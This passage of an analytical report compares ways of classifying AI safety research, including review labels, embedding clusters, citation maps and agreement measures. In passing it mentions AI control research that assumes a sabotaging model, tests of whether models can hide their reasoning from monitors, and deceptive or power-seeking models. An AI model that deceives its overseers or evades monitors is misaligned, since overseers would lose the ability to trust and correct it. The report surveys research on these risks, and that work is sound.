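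Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner and capabilities research as work near the top-left, and would like more researchers to move towards the alignment end. The grid is therefore a way to set priorities as well as describe research. He calls the exact placements subjective. For example, he puts adversarial robustness under engineering because the best defences seem "fairly hacky", even though there is a lot of rigorous science on the attacks.

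The grid doesn't separate prosaic from foundational work. It puts agent foundations in the same row as mechanistic interpretability, which studies trained networks.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, objected in a review of the post that it isn't clear what Ngo is averaging over. She would instead divide methods into *fragile* and *robust*. A fragile method is good enough if people can repair the system after each failure, and a robust one is necessary if even one failure would be unacceptable. This distinction seems easier to apply. For example, a developer can fix a filter that lets through a rude answer, but might not get a second try at stopping an AI system from seizing power.

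### How the 2025 review used the grid

Arb Research labelled the agendas in the 2025 shallow review with a version of this grid, adding a fourth approach, "maths/philosophy", for work that supplies concepts to the others. The labels are the team's "best guess". Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 74 agendas, not counting its entries for companies, and 62 of them have an average, pessimistic or worst-case label. The table breaks down 61 of these by approach and omits only a worst-case agenda on brain-like AI.

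| Approach | Average | Pessimistic | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Behavioural | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Maths or philosophy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Several, or varies | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Average-case engineering is the most crowded cell, with 15 agendas, partly because the review splits iterative alignment (improving models by optimising their outputs) into six. Counting those six as one would reduce the total to 10. Counting papers instead of agendas, however, raises the average case's overall share from 40% of the 62 agendas to 49% of the papers listed under them (327 of 668, including some repeats).

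The cell for worst-case engineering is empty only because the table puts mixed agendas in a separate row. Four worst-case agendas (AI control, debate, Guaranteed-Safe AI and tests for deception) combine engineering with another approach. The other empty cell, for average-case maths or philosophy, is less surprising, since people usually turn to proofs and new concepts when they doubt that ordinary testing will be enough.

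A larger problem with comparing these counts to Ngo's grid is that Ngo's columns mainly describe the situations a model might meet, while Arb Research's mainly describe the kinds of model that training might produce. Arb Research defines the target case as the "part of the distribution over alignment difficulty" that an agenda aims to help with. In its optimistic case, labeled "average", models' written reasoning is faithful and deception is hard for them. In its worst case, power-seeking is widespread and models may deceive people without any practice.

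| Work in Ngo's grid | Ngo's label | Closest agenda in the review | Review's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Pessimistic | Iterative alignment | Average |
| Adversarial robustness | Worst | Safeguards | Average |
| AI control | Worst | Control | Worst |
| Concept-based interpretability | Average | Monitoring concepts | Pessimistic |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Pessimistic | Reverse engineering | Worst |
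| Agent foundations | Worst | Agent foundations | Worst |

Four of the six labels differ. The change of meaning explains the difference over safeguards fairly well. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) covers filters and monitors that must withstand "known and unknown attacks". Ngo's label makes sense because attackers will look for the worst possible input. The review's label also makes sense, because the agenda can succeed without assuming that the model itself is scheming. The differences over interpretability may just be matters of judgement.

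Twelve agendas have none of the three labels. For some, including mild optimisation, the review gives "mixed" or "varies" instead. Five of the twelve concern groups of AI systems, where the difficulty of aligning one model is only part of the problem. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025), on using simple tools for immediate safety problems, has an approach but no target case, perhaps because such tools could help in both easy and hard cases.

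Labels can also change between editions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* labeled capability and safety evaluations both "optimistic" and "pessimistic", but the 2025 edition labels capability evaluations "average".

The review's labels suggest why people merge the two distinctions. Of the nine agendas under "Theory", six are worst-case, three are pessimistic and none is average-case. But 12 of the 18 worst-case agendas are outside "Theory", including AI control and tests of whether models can copy themselves, both of which use present systems.

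### Work that crosses the lines

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, applies new mathematics to trained networks. One of its researchers writes in a post on ARC's website that the plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on 1 request in 10 million, a test with 1 million random requests has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the model receives 100 million requests a day after release, developers should expect ten catastrophic failures daily.

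ARC therefore wants estimators that work from the network's weights and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It has an algorithm for simple networks that estimates their average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. However, the algorithm's accuracy is also an average, taken over random settings of the weights. A trained network's weights aren't random, and someone could in theory scramble them so thoroughly that no practical analysis would reveal more than the network's inputs and outputs do.

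ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms. A strange set of weights may be typical of the process that produced it, so knowing the process could turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. This part of the plan is speculative, and ARC concedes in the post that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

The research is prosaic in its subject and foundational in much of its method. It is harder to classify as average-case or worst-case. The review labels it worst-case, which fits the goal of catching a deceptive model, but the existing algorithm is average-case. ARC is even willing to learn about real-world inputs by sampling them, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped nature to do so.

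Debate is another example. Its supporters hope that, in the limit, arguing convincingly for a true claim is easier than arguing for a false one. Some theorists try to prove *asymptotic guarantees*, meaning that a safety process will meet its specification given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Such a proof could cover every strategy available to a dishonest debater, which would make it worst-case in one respect, but it wouldn't cover a real training run that stopped too early. Arb Research labels asymptotic guarantees pessimistic and debate worst-case. It also lists several debate papers under an average-case agenda on using existing models to align others, so the same technique appears in all three categories.

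AI control is worst-case but empirical. Researchers assume that a model is misaligned and trying to sabotage its work, then test whether monitoring and other precautions can still get useful work out of it safely. This assumption covers the worst model, but a red team usually has to find the worst situation. As Ngo points out, adversarial methods are limited by the abilities of the adversary. A successful defence shows that this red team couldn't beat it, which is weaker than a proof, but the result applies to a system that exists.

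### Whether "prosaic" still separates anything

The leading AI systems are now large trained networks, much as Christiano thought possible in 2016. Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's strategy on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. Some of the most mathematical research, including ARC's, is also about trained networks. If almost every agenda is prosaic, the distinction is no longer much use for classifying them.

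Some research agendas still look beyond current methods. Researchers on the "High-Actuation Spaces" agenda worry that future AI may run on something other than today's chips and linear algebra, so present tools for reading and steering networks wouldn't transfer. Researchers on the brain-like AI agenda expect a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Kosoy suggests that it may be better to find a different path to AI, based from the start on a better understanding. That is partly a claim about what people *should* build, so the success of neural networks doesn't refute it.

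A stronger reason to keep the distinction is that the disagreement is now about superhuman systems. Two researchers can agree that such a system will be a trained network but disagree about whether safety methods developed on weaker networks will work on it. People can correct a model's answers as long as they can tell good ones from bad. Once they can't, training may reward answers that are merely convincing, even though the technology hasn't changed.

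*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* mixes the question of whether work is prosaic or foundational with the target case. Its summary of the assumptions behind iterative alignment includes that language models "might scale to AGI", that "things are generally smooth", that there are no hidden optimisers, and that deceiving people is hard at the first attempt. The review cross-references prosaic alignment beside this list. But a researcher could expect smooth progress to AGI and also expect the resulting models to be deceptive.

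"Prosaic" has lost most of its value as a category, because it would include nearly everything. It is still worth asking which features of present systems each method relies on, and whether those features will last. Human feedback relies on people being able to judge the output, and monitoring written reasoning relies on models continuing to write their reasoning in a form people can follow.

### Different assumptions, same experiment

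Sorting by assumptions can separate methods that look alike. Monitoring a model's written reasoning and extracting knowledge from its internal activity are both ways to find out what a model is thinking. Arb Research labels monitoring average-case and extraction worst-case. Monitoring depends on the text being reasonably faithful, while extraction is meant to work even if the model's output is deceptive. A funder who expects models to be deceptive would want to know this difference before treating the two as substitutes.

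The labels also make researchers look more divided than they are about what to do next. The review lists *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, a stress test of whether models can hide their thinking from a monitor, under both chain-of-thought monitoring (average-case) and AI control (worst-case). An optimist might run such a test to learn how far to rely on monitoring, and a pessimist could use the same models, tasks and monitors to learn how monitoring fails. The result could change either researcher's mind.

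## Clusters found by computer

In all the schemes described so far, people chose the categories. Some researchers instead let software group papers by measured similarity, and then name the groups. They don't have to decide in advance whether unlearning is a black-box technique or where interpretability belongs. But they still choose what data to give the software and how many groups it should look for, and those choices can greatly change the resulting groups.

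### From papers to clusters

Most studies of this kind follow five steps:

1. Choose a *corpus*, the collection of documents to group.
2. Turn each title and abstract into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces. Documents about similar things tend to get similar numbers.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions. A method such as UMAP replaces each long list with a shorter one while trying to keep similar documents close together. With two numbers per document, researchers can draw a map.
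4. Cluster the documents according to how close together they are.
5. Name the clusters. A person can read some of the papers, or a language model can do it. For *Real Deep Research for AI, Robotics and Beyond* (2025), a model summarised 50 papers drawn at random from each cluster.

A common method for the fourth step is *k-means*. The researcher picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the grouping that makes this total as small as possible:

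J = Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here Cⱼ is one of the k clusters, μⱼ is its centre (the average of its documents), and ‖x − μⱼ‖ is the distance from document x to that centre. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each document to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose five papers have embeddings of two numbers each: A = (1, 1), B = (1, 3), C = (5, 2), D = (9, 1) and E = (9, 3). With k = 2 and provisional centres at A and C, paper B joins A, while D and E join C. The centres move to (1, 2) and (7.67, 2). Every paper is still nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops, with J = 14.67. If the provisional centres are at C and D instead, C ends up with A and B, and J is again 14.67. C is halfway between the two pairs, but k-means assigns every paper to exactly one cluster,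 so C is grouped with one pair or the other depending on the provisional centres.

| Clusters (k) | Lowest possible J |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68 |
| 2 | 14.67 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 |

J keeps falling as k increases, until every paper has its own cluster, so researchers can't choose k by minimizing J. They usually look for the point after which adding clusters lowers J only slightly. In this example, that could be two or three clusters.

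Another method, HDBSCAN, groups documents in crowded regions and leaves the documents between them unassigned. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used it on papers from the ICLR conference and found 113 clusters. Leaving documents unassigned suits papers like C better, but here it left 12,102 papers (33.5%) without a category. The minimum cluster size was 50, so a subject with fewer papers could not have had its own cluster.

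Studies also differ in how far they reduce the dimensions before clustering. The ICLR study went from 1,024 numbers per paper to 50 and then clustered. *Whose fairness?* (2026) clustered 692 papers on AI bias using only their two map coordinates. The paper's reason is that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, all points tend to be about equally far apart. But two coordinates can't preserve all the original distances, so some papers that are neighbours on the map may not have been close in the original space.

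### Five clusters of alignment research

For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected papers, blogs, books, newsletters, wikis and interview transcripts. They clustered only the two largest sources: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers share ideas, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They used a model called SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then grouped the embeddings into five clusters with k-means and used UMAP to draw the map.

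| Cluster | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork |
| Value alignment | 670 | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
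| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics, ethics and military questions |

(These sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the two sources' listed total. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

They chose each cluster's name after looking at who had published most in it, then checked the name against the cluster's most frequent words. Different people dominated different clusters, even though the text given to SPECTER did not include authors' names. This is some evidence that the clusters match real communities. But the match is loose, since Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters.

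The clusters don't follow a single principle. "Agent" and "tool" describe kinds of AI system, "foundations" describes an approach, and "governance" is a different field of study. Articles on foundations, values and governance mostly came from the Alignment Forum, while those on agents and tools mostly came from arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues interpret this as a difference between theoretical and applied research. It could also partly reflect writing style, since the opening paragraphs of a forum post don't read much like an abstract.

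Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to find alignment papers they had missed. It learned to distinguish the arXiv papers in their collection from other papers that these cited. On papers held back for testing, it achieved an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The classifier also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics, which is a much easier test.

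They then ran the classifier on the AI section of arXiv, kept papers that scored above 75%, and redrew the map with these included. The clusters stayed in place, which is some evidence that the method is stable. But the classifier had learned from the original collection, so it would tend to find papers like those already on the map.

Kirchner and colleagues concede that the number of clusters "has a subjective component" and that similar text doesn't imply similar methods or a shared research agenda. For example, a paper proposing debate as a safety method and one arguing that debate can't work would use many of the same words.

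### Grouping by citation

Researchers can also group papers by what they cite. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) represents each paper by its list of references, on the principle that papers about related problems tend to cite the same earlier work. This can bring together papers that use different vocabulary for the same problem. (SPECTER is a hybrid, since its training on text also made use of citations.)

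For its 2022 study of three areas of AI safety, CSET started from a map of the world's scientific literature that software had already divided into clusters by citation. The task was to find the clusters that contained safety research:

1. CSET listed keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what people want instead of following a fixed formula).
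2. It found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. Its analysts read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant.

This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
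|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The reward-learning estimates are the least certain. CSET reports 56% for one cluster in its appendix but 81% for the same cluster in the main text. Much of the work in these clusters was about making robots respond to their users, and CSET found that reward learning fitted the idea of AI safety less neatly than the other two areas.

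CSET concluded that adversarial examples dominated robustness research, and wondered whether the topic's prestige had led researchers to neglect related problems. CSET's choice of keywords may partly explain this dominance. The keywords included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but not "distributional shift", which CSET left out because so many areas of machine learning use the term. A cluster about distributional shift was therefore less likely to make the list of 42.

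One cluster outside all three areas contained 1,268 works on the future of AI. Its most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Amodei and colleagues. The two have little in common, but the same audience cites both, so clustering by citation grouped a paper that helped to define technical safety research with works on futurism. Most of the research on the paper's problems was outside this cluster.

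Citation clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. The map had a major update before CSET published its study, and none of the eight clusters still existed in its original form, though each had a fairly close successor. The current version has nearly 92,000 clusters and uses text similarity as well as citations, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the map.

### Words that occur together

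In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) clustered words instead of papers. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that also contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works, which brought the total to 2,783 candidates. Of these, 383 remained after screening, which excluded papers that gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow domain.

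Software then linked terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. The terms formed four clusters: the human and social concerns behind the research, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and adversarial attacks and defences. A paper can contain terms from several clusters, so they don't divide the papers into separate groups.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted papers by reading them and sorting them by hand into eight types of risk, building on a DeepMind categorisation. The largest type was noise and outliers in data, followed by lack of monitoring. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", which included papers directly about existential risk and theoretical work on agents that resist correction. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues the tradition of ordinary safety engineering.

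Their review shows that a large body of such work exists, but it can't show how common each kind is across the field, because the search term "robust" brings in papers on noisy data and the focus on peer review leaves out most preprints and all forum posts. Forum posts made up three quarters of the articles listed in Kirchner and colleagues' collection, and the largest cluster there was alignment foundations, with 31% of the clustered total. In each study, then, the largest category was a kind of work that the choice of sources favoured.

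### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is a third kind of link, besides text and citations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used it to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main subject was neither, leaving 6,442. They classed the 2,874 papers with only safety keywords as safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed.

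In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Randomly shuffling the category labels gave significantly lower figures, so the separation is unlikely to be due to chance. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

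The distances between authors also give mixed results. In the network, 23.6% of safety pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

Keyword lists defined the study's two groups, so the study did not discover them. A paper on "interpretability" matched the safety list, and one on "algorithmic audit" matched the ethics list. Two annotators checked the second filter by judging 120 of the language model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 cases, which is exactly 92.5%, so the reported figure appears to be the raw agreement rate. If each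 had accepted 80% of the papers, for instance, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa about 0.77.

*Whose Safety?* later moved most of the papers it re-examined from this "safety" group into other categories. The co-authorship network may well be accurate, but it includes people because their papers contain certain words.

### Reading 55,794 abstracts

Language models have made it easy to sort very large numbers of papers into predefined categories. *The Guardrail*, a website that tracks new safety papers, uses one every day to assign them to 10 areas and 52 tags. This is classification rather than clustering, because a person writes the list of categories and the model only assigns papers to them.

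The largest such count of AI safety papers appeared in 2026. A team had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (risks from frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

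The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

| Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Safety of multi-agent systems | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
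| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms | 5 |
| Biological risk | 3 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 2 |

("Model organisms" are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.) Nine of the 17 subdomains have fewer than 50 papers. HDBSCAN couldn't have found any of these nine with the minimum cluster size used in the ICLR study, which is a good reason to fix categories in advance when looking for small or new subjects.

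The list has no "other" category and no heading for goal misgeneralisation. A model might classify Brown and Young's maze study as alignment training, because it is about what training produces, or as adversarial robustness, because the agents faced unfamiliar mazes. The totals would not show that the classification was uncertain. Interpretability is also hard to separate from explainable AI, which belongs to a class outside safety, and this boundary matters because interpretability is the largest subdomain.

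The team revised its instructions to the model until the results met its criteria, and published them along with the model's reasoning for every paper. Anyone can therefore check individual decisions, but the write-up gives no rate of agreement with human readers. The model classed only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it can't have wrongly included more than 0.3% of them, but it could have missed some. If it missed five, the 25-fold rise in share would be about 16-fold. A few wrong decisions would change the rise since 2023 much less, because the count went from 101 papers to 999. Some of that rise may reflect how authors describe their work, since the model classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone.

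Other studies suggest that agreement between models and people can be modest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) annotated 3,555 papers by hand under two sets of categories, and had a model score how far each paper engaged with both AI safety and AI ethics. They scored 272 of the papers themselves, and agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for how far a paper integrated the two fields. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found these persuasive, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are weaker evidence of accuracy, because the human scores were no longer independent of the model's. Agreement can also be low between runs of the same model, as in the ICLR study, where two runs labelled 50 papers against a rubric and agreed at a kappa of only 0.29.

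### Why another count is 200 times larger

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and that annual output grew by 312% over the period. The conference count includes only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, about 1% of the papers accepted in those years.

Most of the 200-fold gap comes from the size of the corpus. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's corpus held more than 2 million articles, about 100 times as many as the conferences accepted. The remaining factor of two comes from safety's larger share of ETO's corpus, which is probably due in large part to the different definitions. ETO describes its definition as "broad by design". It covers noisy data and the training of users as well as bias and explainability, and much of this work would fall in other classes in the conference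 count.

The conference count's overall share of 4.2% is higher than ETO's 2%, despite its narrower definition, because three quarters of its safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, after ETO's period ends. For 2019 to 2024, the conference share is 1.9%, compared with a rough estimate of nearly 3% from ETO's figures. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors in those years, 21% of its total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up about 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles altogether.

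ETO's figures come from a classifier that imitates human judgements. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of articles, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers relabelled 256 of them and agreed 75% of the time. The classifier learned mostly from rules based on keywords, text patterns and dates. In testing, 73.1% of the articles it marked as relevant were relevant according to the hand labels (its *precision*), and it found 79.8% of the relevant articles (its *recall*).

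If those rates held for all 45,000 articles, about 12,000 of them would be mistakes, and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 others. The true total would be around 41,000, which is fairly close to the classifier's count, but a reading list made from its results would still include the mistakes and lack the missed articles. The count itself might be further off, because the test articles came from a collection that ETO had partly assembled from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety is much rarer among ordinary AI papers, so a larger share of the articles marked as safety there would probably be mistakes.

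### Are the results unbiased?

Kirchner and colleagues call their analysis "unbiased", which is fair in the sense that they didn't tell k-means to look for governance or foundations, and someone with the same data and settings could repeat the analysis. They also tried several settings for UMAP and found that the map became unstable only at very small values. *Whose fairness?* similarly reran its analysis with the software's default settings.

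Repeating an analysis with new settings can't correct choices made before the software runs, the most important of which is which papers to include. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader began with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out the safety research. The trader acknowledges that the database of nearly 4,000 papers favours work connected to the first 350 and under-represents blog posts. Any clustering of that database would inherit both problems, even with a neutral algorithm.

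The choice of embedding determines which papers count as similar. The embeddings described here capture mostly subject matter, so they suit a map of topics better than a map of threats or assumptions. If an optimist and a pessimist describe the same experiment in their abstracts, clustering won't separate their papers. The number of clusters also affects the result. With k = 5, Kirchner and colleagues' headings don't include interpretability or robustness, which might have had their own clusters with a larger k. Finally, someone has to name the clusters, and most readers will remember the names better than the papers grouped under them.

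The claim is too strong, because clustering removes one source of bias, an author's fixed idea of the categories, but leaves most of the others. Unlike a hand-made list, it can still produce groupings its users didn't expect, as when CSET found Amodei and colleagues' paper beside Kurzweil's book.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) asked a language model to update its taxonomy, with poor results. It also tried automated clustering and reports that "it wasn't very good", but gives no measurements, so this is weak evidence about the method in general. The failure isn't surprising, though, because some of the review's agendas group work by shared aims or by particular people, which titles and abstracts may not reveal.

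Language models also assigned links to agendas for the review, but they made systematic omissions, and the team ended up reclassifying the papers by hand. Some errors remained. Someone from one of the listed projects pointed out in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the project's three outputs had correct links but apparently invented titles, and that the critique listed for it didn't seem to exist.

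*Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* divided the work similarly on a smaller scale. It used GPT-4o to propose a category for each paper, then reviewed those choices by hand and changed some of them. The report published the final labels but noted that the best category isn't always clear when a paper touches on several areas.

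## The same research under different schemes

Every scheme described so far has awkward cases, but they don't show how much the schemes disagree overall. One way to find out is to sort the same few projects under several of them. Take these eight:

- **Reward model:** learning from people's preferences how to score a system's outputs
- **Features:** finding interpretable features in a network's internal activity
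- **Weapon test:** testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon
- **Debate:** having models argue against each other in front of a judge
- **Jailbreak defence:** stopping prompts that get round a model's safety training
- **Agent theory:** working out a formal theory of agents
- **Data filtering:** removing hazardous text from training data
- **Cooperation:** getting several AI systems to work together

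### Eight projects in six schemes

The placements below are this report's own. The threat column uses Google DeepMind's four areas of risk, and the technique column uses the top-level headings of the 2025 shallow review. An asterisk marks a project that fits its category only loosely. If a project fits two categories, the table lists the closer fit first. A dash means the scheme has no suitable category.

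| Project | 2018 triad | Hazard category | Outer or inner | Threat | Technique | Lifecycle stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Specification | Alignment | Outer | Misalignment | Black-box | Training |
| Features | Assurance | Monitoring | Inner; outer | Misalignment; misuse | White-box | Testing; deployment |
| Weapon test | Assurance\* | Monitoring | – | Misuse | Evals | Testing |
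| Debate | Specification; assurance | Alignment; monitoring | Outer | Misalignment | Make AI solve it; black-box | Training |
| Jailbreak defence | Robustness | Robustness; monitoring | Inner\* | Misuse | Black-box | Deployment; training |
| Agent theory | Specification\* | Alignment\* | – | Misalignment\* | Theory | – |
| Data filtering | – | Monitoring | – | Misuse | Black-box | Data |
| Cooperation | – | Systemic safety | – | Structural risks | Multi-agent first | Deployment\* |

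In 27 of the 48 cells, the research fits comfortably into one category. In 8 it fits into two, in 6 the placement is forced, and the remaining 7 cells are empty. Only the reward model fits comfortably into one category in every column.

The hazard placements follow the text of the 2021 paper fairly closely, though some may look odd. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss hazardous capabilities under monitoring, where they recommend both testing models for such capabilities and training models never to acquire them. Data filtering is one way to do the latter, so it falls under monitoring even though it doesn't involve monitoring anything. In their chapter on alignment, they suggest checking models' claims, "possibly through an adversarial truth-finding process", which sounds much like debate, but they present this as a contribution from monitoring. They mention cooperation only as something that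 "may emerge as a research area" within systemic safety.

The technique column has the fewest problems, with seven of the eight projects fitting comfortably. This is partly because most of the project descriptions name a method, and partly because the shallow review's headings aren't limited to one principle of division. The outer/inner column follows its principle much more consistently, but half of the projects don't fit anywhere in it.

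### Measuring agreement with the Rand index

Two schemes can group projects identically while using different names for the groups, so counting matching labels wouldn't measure their agreement. The *Rand index* compares pairs of items instead. Eight projects make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. Two schemes agree on a pair if both put its members in the same category, or if both put them in different categories. The index is the share of pairs on which they agree:

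R = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) ÷ all pairs

In this calculation, a project placed in two categories counts only under the first one listed, and a forced placement counts like any other. A project with no placement counts as the only member of its own category.

The triad and the hazard categories give the highest score of any two columns. Threat and technique tie for the lowest.

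| Pairs of projects | Triad and hazard | Threat and technique |
|---|---|---|
| Together in both schemes | 4 | 1 |
| Apart in both schemes | 22 | 17 |
| Together only in the first | 0 | 8 |
| Together only in the second | 2 | 2 |
| **Rand index** | **26 ÷ 28 = 0.93** | **18 ÷ 28 = 0.64** |

The triad and the hazard categories both group the reward model, debate and agent theory together, and features with the weapon test. They differ only on data filtering, which the hazard categories put with features and the weapon test. Jailbreak defence and data filtering are the only pair that the threat and technique schemes both group together.

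A score of 0.64 may sound like moderate agreement, but it isn't. Any scheme with several categories keeps most pairs apart, so two unrelated schemes will agree about many pairs by accident. DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge (2026), in *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers*, note that unadjusted scores tend to be large even for random groupings. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this:

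adjusted R = (R − E) ÷ (1 − E)

E is the average score after shuffling the projects at random while keeping the size of each category. The threat scheme groups 9 of the 28 pairs together and the technique scheme groups 3, so shuffling would put an average of 9 × 3 ÷ 28 = 0.96 pairs together in both. The actual number is 1, so E and the score are both 0.64 to two decimal places, and the adjusted index is only 0.01. For the triad and the hazard categories, E is 0.70 and the adjusted index is 0.76.

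Empty cells can also inflate the score. The outer/inner and lifecycle columns score 0.89, although the outer/inner column leaves out half of the projects and only one pair of projects is grouped together in both columns. If the four missing projects shared a "neither" category, the score would fall to 0.68. DeWolfe and colleagues avoid this choice with a measure that distinguishes an item in no category from an item alone in its category.

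*Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) describes the *Omega index* as an extension of the adjusted Rand index, and it allows for double placements. It counts how many categories a pair shares in each scheme, and the schemes agree on that pair if the two numbers are equal. When every double placement counts, the triad and the hazard categories agree on 21 pairs, and threat and technique agree on 14. The same correction for chance then gives 0.48 and −0.09, where a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance. The first two schemes are still more similar than the second two, but the difference is smaller than under the Rand index. DeWolfe and colleagues consider the Omega index harsh because it treats a pair that shares two categories in one scheme and one in the other as a complete disagreement.

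Eight projects can illustrate the method, but they can't establish how similar the schemes are, because one debatable decision can change a score a great deal. Moving features from misalignment to misuse, its second entry in the threat column, would raise the score for hazard and threat from 0.75 to 0.89. Counting data filtering as a way of restricting behaviour, and so putting it under assurance, would make the triad and the hazard categories agree on all 28 pairs.

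### The same comparison with 4,317 papers

The 1,882 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* re-examined belong to a larger comparison. It covers 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted into ethics, safety and explainability, with the new classes across the top:

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
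| Safety (1,882) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability (344) | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

These percentages imply a Rand index of about 0.69, or 0.35 after correcting for chance. Most of the agreement comes from ethics papers, which mostly stay grouped together, while safety and explainability papers are split across categories. *Whose Safety?* also reports much higher agreement for papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability (96.6%), than for papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (37.3%).

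### Separate and combined taxonomies

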